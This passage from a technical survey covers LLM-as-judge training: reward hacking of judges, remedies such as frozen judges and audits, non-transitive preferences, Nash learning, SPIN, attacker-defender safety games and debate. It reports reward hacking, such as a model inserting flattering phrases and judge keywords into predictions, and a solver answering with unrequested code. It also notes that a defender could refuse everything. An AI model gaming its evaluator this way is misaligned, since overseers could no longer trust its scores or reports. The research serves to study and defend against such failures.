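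Surprisingly, showing the judge the answer on only 1% of problems is nearly enough. This may be partly because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". Suppose that, without a shown answer, the judge gives an honest solution a "Yes" with probability 0.97 and a wrong but persuasive one 0.99. Persuasion then raises the reward by about 0.02 on each of those problems. When the judge can see that the solution is wrong, the probability of "Yes" might fall to 0.0001, which lowers the reward by about 9.2. Averaged over all problems, persuasion adds 0.02 and subtracts 0.09, so honest solutions get the higher reward. If the reward were the plain probability, persuasion would add 0.02 and subtract only 0.01. A system with a different reward might therefore need many more labels.

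A model can exploit a separate judge in a similar way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer, phone or website will respond to an action. An AI judge scored the predictions for qualities such as factuality and consistency. The model started inserting praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions, though neither made the predictions more accurate.

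The Qwen team responded with three changes. They mixed in a reward from programs that check some predictions exactly, at a nine-to-one ratio of judge to program. They instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable. They also removed the model's reasoning, so the judge received only the prediction. Training was stable with this design, but the team used the changes together, so their separate effects are unclear.

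### Language Self-Play

Open-ended instructions, such as a request for advice, have no answer key. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write instructions as the proposer and follow them as the solver. A separate reward model scored the responses. In the basic version, the solver received that score, and the proposer received the negative of the average score over several responses to the same instruction. This made the game zero-sum, so the proposer gained from any instruction that produced bad responses.

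Some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, because code scored well even if nobody had asked for it. The researchers then added a quality score, Q, which a frozen copy of the starting model assigned on a seven-point checklist:

$$\text{solver: } R+Q \qquad\qquad \text{proposer: } -\bar{R}+\bar{Q}$$

The bars denote averages over the responses. Both roles are now rewarded for quality, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Two of the seven points depend only on whether the instruction is clear. The solver's training compares responses to the same instruction, so these points mostly cancel out there. They serve to keep the proposer's instructions sensible. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

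They compared the trained models with the original, which would win a third of comparisons against itself, tie a third and lose a third:

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0% |
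| Reinforcement learning, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

If the benchmark has its usual 805 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Self-play matched training on Alpaca, which is a good result for a method that needs no ready-made instructions. However, an OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions, so this result doesn't show how self-play compares with training on human-written requests. The evidence for the quality score comes mainly from the last two rows and the degenerate runs. But the degenerate runs also used a different reward model, which the researchers found unreliable with every method they tried, so some of the improvement may come from the better reward model.

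The examples suggest a slower kind of drift. After 500 steps, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The later two requests are clear and hard, so they satisfy both parts of the reward, but hardly anyone would make them. Kuba and colleagues attribute a drop in performance on a set of ordinary chatbot requests to the orderly style of the generated instructions. A later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports gains in mathematics and coding.

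### Which remedies last

Freezing the judge has the best-controlled evidence. Zhu and colleagues changed some of Llama-3.1-8B's first-round labels so that a chosen share agreed with GPT-5. After that first round, they continued either with the current model as judge or with a frozen copy of the original. The table shows changes in the percentage of good answers:

| Correct labels in round one | Change in round one | Further change, current judge | Further change, frozen judge |
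|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | About 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | About 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

In the middle two rows, the wrong labels did almost no harm at first. Nearly all the damage came later, from a judge that had changed along with the answers. This later damage is the strongest evidence for shared drift and for a positive k in the toy model. With no added errors, the current judge did slightly better than the frozen one (92.2% against 91.5%), so freezing the judge protects against this damage but gives up some improvement.

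A frozen judge still has fixed errors, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy peaked and then declined under two frozen outside judges. They also saw little difference between a current and a frozen copy of Qwen as the judge, but compared the two only in the shorter runs. The results are compatible, because three rounds of DPO apply much less pressure to a judge than a long reinforcement learning run. Freezing the judge therefore removes the feedback between answerer and judge but only delays reward hacking.

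Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps one model but limits how far training can change its verdicts. They measure which directions in the weights would change the verdicts on 16 sample answers and halve the part of each update that lies in those directions. Llama-3.2-3B then finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still below its starting point. The method removes good changes along with bad ones. In a healthy run, about 45% of what it removed would have made the judge better, and at least 40% would have made it worse.

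More detailed rubrics leave the judge less room for error, but it can still misapply them. Rubrics still matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues' first judge agreed with people on 65% of pairs when the rubric used additive points, compared with 27% when it presented the same scale as a multiple-choice question. Stopping training early keeps the gains and avoids the collapse, but the model remains just as exploitable if training resumes.

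Of the remedies in these studies, only outside labels and exact checks correct the reward itself. The evidence that they work covers only the length of the runs and comes mostly from problems with definite answers.

### Why values are harder to anchor

In mathematics, 1% of true answers nearly stopped the collapse because those answers were certainly right. Nobody can produce equally certain labels for most questions about values. Whether a reply is kind, fair or too cautious depends on the situation, and reasonable people disagree. Features such as length and confidence can mislead human labelers as well as AI judges. Checking a result usually reveals an arithmetic error, but the harm from bad advice may appear months later and never be traced to the advice.

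Written principles and human audits can partly anchor a model's judgments of its own outputs. A constitution's text doesn't change during training, so developers can check whether a judgment fits it. Some principles are also fairly concrete, and people will usually agree on whether a reply contains instructions for making a weapon. But if the same model applies the principles and learns from the results, its interpretation of them can drift even though the text stays the same.

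Audits address that directly and need few outside labels. Zhu and colleagues compared a healthy run, where the judge was right about 91% of the time, with a damaged one, where it was right 74% of the time. Using 32 outside labels, their estimates of the judge's accuracy averaged 90.5% and 73.3%, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. A developer could collect that many labels after every round.

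A model acting as a judge can also reward qualities that no program checks. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about a passage, using both known answers and the model's own verdict on whether the passage supported each answer. When tested on passages that contradict common knowledge, the model followed the passage 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for training on known answers alone, but its average accuracy on the original tasks fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

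Small audits mostly catch common errors. If a judge approves a seriously harmful reply once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 256 will miss the problem 77% of the time, and training may be making such replies more common. Auditors could improve their chances by first checking answers where the current judge disagrees with its saved earlier versions. This would expose drift, but not errors the judge has made from the start.

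## Non-transitive preferences and games between policies

A judge that compares answers in pairs can prefer them in a loop, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A group of people can do the same, even if each person's preferences are consistent. A judge that gives every answer a single score can't form such a loop, though its scores may drift.

### Three groups and three answers

The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers to the same question:

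| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore loses to another by two to one, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*. If a model starts with A and we repeatedly train it to beat its latest version, it moves to C, then B, then back to A, and each new version wins two thirds of its comparisons with the previous one.

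*TAME* (2026) constructs the same loop from test scores. Version A scores 90%, 60% and 30% on three test categories, version B scores 30%, 90% and 60%, and version C scores 60%, 30% and 90%. If developers accept any new version that does better in most categories, they can replace A with B, B with C and C with A forever, even though all three average 60%. Requiring each new version to raise the average would prevent this, because an average that only rises can't return to an earlier value.

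### What a single reward score returns

Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a reward r and predicts that people prefer answer i to answer j with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Elo formula on a different scale. The log-odds of each preference equal a difference between two rewards, so they must add up to zero around any loop. In Condorcet's example each log-odds is ln 2, or 0.69, and the total is 2.08. No set of rewards can produce that, and a larger network or more data would not help. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward can reproduce the direction of every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

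Training still assigns rewards to all three. If the data contain each pair equally often, the rewards are equal, and the model predicts ties where people actually split two to one. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that with unequal data, the result depends on which pairs people compared. Suppose 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and only 10% between C and A. The best fit then ranks A above B above C and predicts that people prefer A to C 68% of the time, when they actually prefer C to A 67% of the time.

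*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes the general result for weak preferences, which is that the fitted rewards keep the ranked part and discard the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues proved a similar split for games.

Small changes in the population can also have large effects. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, A gets a slightly higher reward than B or C. A model that fully maximises the reward will then always answer A, although 66% of people prefer C to A.

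### Learning an equilibrium instead

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, replaces the reward model with a *preference model*. This takes two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy, π, that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

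$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three equal groups, it gives each answer a third of the time. When the first group grows to 34%, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C.

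Munos and colleagues argue that mixing answers represents diverse preferences better than always giving the same one. This is true when preferences form a cycle, but Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium mixes answers only if no answer beats all the others by majority. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always answers A, even though the other 49% prefer something else.

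There are several ways to train towards the equilibrium. *Self-play preference optimisation* (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, uses the multiplicative weights rule:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

Each update makes an answer more likely if it tends to beat the current model's answers. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule makes the model spiral away from the equilibrium, so the convergence guarantee covers only the average of all the versions. After T rounds with a suitably small step size, the exploitability of that average is at most proportional to 1/√T.

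Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a pull towards a reference policy ρ, usually the model before this training. It first mixes the current policy with the reference, then improves on the mixture:

$$\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\tau}\rho^{\,\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

The reference works much as it does in the regularised dynamics for games, except that the opponent also moves towards it. The latest policy itself now converges, but to the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty of strength τ for leaving the reference. With step sizes that shrink over time, its Kullback–Leibler distance from that equilibrium is at most

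$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

With τ = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds. Convergence may be much faster in practice, but the theorem guarantees little about a run of a few rounds.

Optimistic updates can converge without the penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, with these updates, the latest policy converges geometrically after an initial period if some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. This condition is demanding for a language model, because most possible strings of text are nonsense and belong in no equilibrium.

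### What the practical versions give up

These guarantees assume a table with one adjustable probability per answer. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so Wu and colleagues sample several per prompt, estimate how often each beats the others, and train the network to minimise

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

The ½ replaces a normalising term that takes a lot of computation to estimate. The theorem covers the average of all versions of the model, but not the single trained model used in practice. Nash-MD is designed to make the last version usable, but its implementation for language models replaces the exact update with noisy gradient steps.

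The preference model is also a proxy for human preferences, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors, as with any frozen judge. If the preference model is faulty, even a true equilibrium policy may be one that is very good at exploiting those errors.

In the reported results, SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 percentage points, to 28.5%, and brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 38.8%. It needed only 60,000 prompts and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. But meta-rewarding gave the same Llama model a slightly higher win rate without seeking an equilibrium, so we can't tell from these figures whether handling cycles helped.

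Munos and colleagues tested their methods on summarization, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons and plain self-play in 59.2%, while plain self-play beat RLHF in 48.9%. They warn against using these results to compare Nash learning with RLHF, because they used a different kind of learned judge for each and did not tune them carefully. The comparison between Nash-MD and plain self-play is fairer, and it suggests that the mixed opponent helped.

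Their results contain a loop. A model that averages past policies beats the RLHF model 51.0% of the time, the RLHF model beats the self-play model 51.1% of the time, and the self-play model beats the averaged one 51.2% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise, and the three models are the end points of separate runs, not successive versions of one model.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward score in the preference model and adds a separate cyclic term. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 57.6% with a 2B model and from 70.1% to 71.0% with an 8B model. These gains are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic, because picking a best answer mostly tests ranking, and the researchers found that the cyclic term had probably learned some ranking information too.

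They also changed the training game to emphasise the ranked part first and gradually bring in the cyclic part. With the 2B preference model, this method won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark after three rounds, against 40.9% for SPPO with an ordinary reward model. The difference is large enough to be interesting, but it combines the effects of a better preference model and a new training schedule.

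### How often judges contradict themselves

If a judge tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of all triples would form a loop. Language-model judges usually produce far fewer loops.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time. Its verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions whichever models it compared. Some of the non-transitivity came from *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

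Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four judges to compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a loop. Depending on the judge and criterion, between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one loop. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a 2% rate means about one loop per document on average. Gupta and Kumar also tried a ranking method that removes loops by reversing as few verdicts as possible. It did not consistently improve agreement with people, which they interpret as a sign that the loops are scattered noise.

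Published rates of non-transitivity are not always comparable. The measure in *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts cases where a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. These cases violate transitivity but don't create a cycle of preferences for a learner to follow. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes 85% to 90% of violations to ties. It also found that more capable judges were not always more consistent.

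A cycle in a model's preferences need not come from noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several internally consistent rankings. Its combined choices could then form a cycle, as the three groups' choices do. Averaging repeated verdicts would not remove such a cycle.

The evidence from people is mixed too. Xing found a cyclic part in human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, larger than sampling noise would explain. Preferences can have a cyclic part and still give a clear ranking, so this does not mean that the votes contain Condorcet cycles. Xing suggests that the cyclic part could come from limited attention. People notice some differences easily and miss others, so the strengths of their preferences don't sum consistently across pairs, even when the direction of each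 preference is right.

*TASTE* (2026) looked for cycles in professional designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in 21.1% of cases. The observed rates were at or below that level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. Opposed factions like those in Condorcet's example would have pushed the rates above 21.1%. The designers seem to have shared a weak common ranking.

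Theory gives a more pessimistic picture, but it probably doesn't apply to large populations. Liu and colleagues consider people who each rank n answers by repeatedly picking the next one with probability proportional to its quality. With at least three people, a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. With exactly three, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n. However, in this model the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the quality of those two, so a large enough crowd would rank the answers by quality and produce no cycle. The theorem is more a reason to worry about small panels of labellers than evidence that the public has cyclic preferences.

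### Whether a real training run would cycle

The closest analysis comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They study repeated preference training with three settings:

- α is how closely the reference follows the current model. It is 0 for a fixed reference and 1 if every round resets the reference to the latest version.
- λ is the share of compared answers that come from the current model, with the rest from a fixed source.
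- η is the step size, which is larger when the penalty for leaving the reference is weaker.

Suppose each answer in a three-way cycle beats the next with probability ½ + a. Chen and colleagues proved that the model never settles on the equal mixture, even if it starts nearby, when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

The table shows how large ηλ must be for a strong cycle like Condorcet's, and for one among answers that are nearly tied:

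| α | Each answer wins 67% | Each answer wins 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 38 |
| 1 | Any positive value | Any positive value |

A penalty strength of 0.1, a common choice in preference training, corresponds to a step size of 10. If all answers come from the current model, that step size would sustain a strong cycle with α at 0.5 or 0.9, but it is far too small to sustain a weak one. Under SPPO (bottom row), any cycle eventually keeps the model moving, but at a step size of 10, one trip around a small loop would take about 8 rounds for the strong cycle and 55 for the weak one. Huang and colleagues trained for three rounds, so even a strong cycle would not have completed half a loop.

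Chen and colleagues simulated these dynamics using human ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that scores each answer on several qualities. Many of the cyclic cases oscillated when α or ηλ was large. In transitive cases, the same settings put almost all the probability on the top answer. However, they chose one quality at random for each pair of answers, so one pair might be compared on correctness and the next on brevity. This can create preference cycles that no individual rater had. Even so, only 118 cyclic cases remained after filtering, compared with 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The simulation updated tables of four probabilities and did not train a language model.

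A language model is also less likely to cycle because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. If the judge prefers longer answers to shorter ones in one loop and the reverse in another, the two loops' effects on training may largely cancel. For the model to cycle, a loop would have to involve a general trait, such as tone or level of detail, and run in the same direction across many prompts. Xu and colleagues found no loops among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and showed each pair in both orders. This suggests that a consistent loop is unlikely, at least with a strong judge.

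Nobody appears to have documented a preference cycle in a real language-model training run. The closest finding, cited in *TAME*, is that models asked to rewrite a text repeatedly can alternate between two versions, but this involves no training. The measured rates of non-transitivity seem too low, and too concentrated among near-ties, to make cycling a leading concern. Still, the lack of documented cycles is weak evidence that they don't happen, because most studies test each version of the model against one fixed opponent and stop after a few rounds. A better test would be a round-robin among all the versions from a run of 20 or more rounds, with the frozen preference model as judge.

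### Playing against human demonstrations

SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids cycles by deciding in advance which answer wins. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the model answers each prompt, then trains with DPO on pairs that label its own answer the loser and a human-written answer the winner. The updated model then writes the losing answers for the next round.

The method stops by construction. At the start of each round, the expected DPO update is proportional to

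$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{human}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

If the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, the two terms cancel. The demonstrations give training an external reference, but they also limit how good the model can get, since training pushes it away from answers better than the human ones as well as worse ones. With a finite set of demonstrations, the model may start memorising them before its answers match the human distribution.

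### Attackers and defenders

Safety training can use a game much closer to league training. An attacker model acts as an exploiter by writing prompts meant to make a defender model behave badly, and the defender learns to respond safely. A separate judge decides whether the attack worked.

Cycling is plausible here because each side gains by countering the other. The defender may learn to resist the latest kind of attack while forgetting an older one, which the attacker can then use again. Keeping old attacks in training should help for the same reason that old opponents help in games. However, KataGo kept losing to new variants of the ring attack, which suggests that this may not be enough.

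The rewards also need more care than in StarCraft. A defender that refuses every request is very hard to attack, so it needs a separate reward for being useful. An attacker can also win by finding harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags, which would teach the defender to avoid them.

### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The debaters play a zero-sum game and improve by self-play. Neither debater can change the judge, so the judge is the anchor, though a much less reliable one than the rules of chess. Debate works only if it is easier to expose a false argument than to make one convincing, because otherwise self-play will just make the debaters more persuasive.

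Xing distinguishes two reasons why answers can be hard to compare: they are almost equally good, or an important difference between them is hard to notice. In both cases people split about evenly, and a reward model rates the answers as equal. Debate could help in the second case, because a debater has a reason to point out a hidden flaw in the other side's answer, which could let the judge make an informed choice instead of a guess. But the debater has just as much reason to point out a flaw that isn't there, so the result depends on whether the judge can check the claim.
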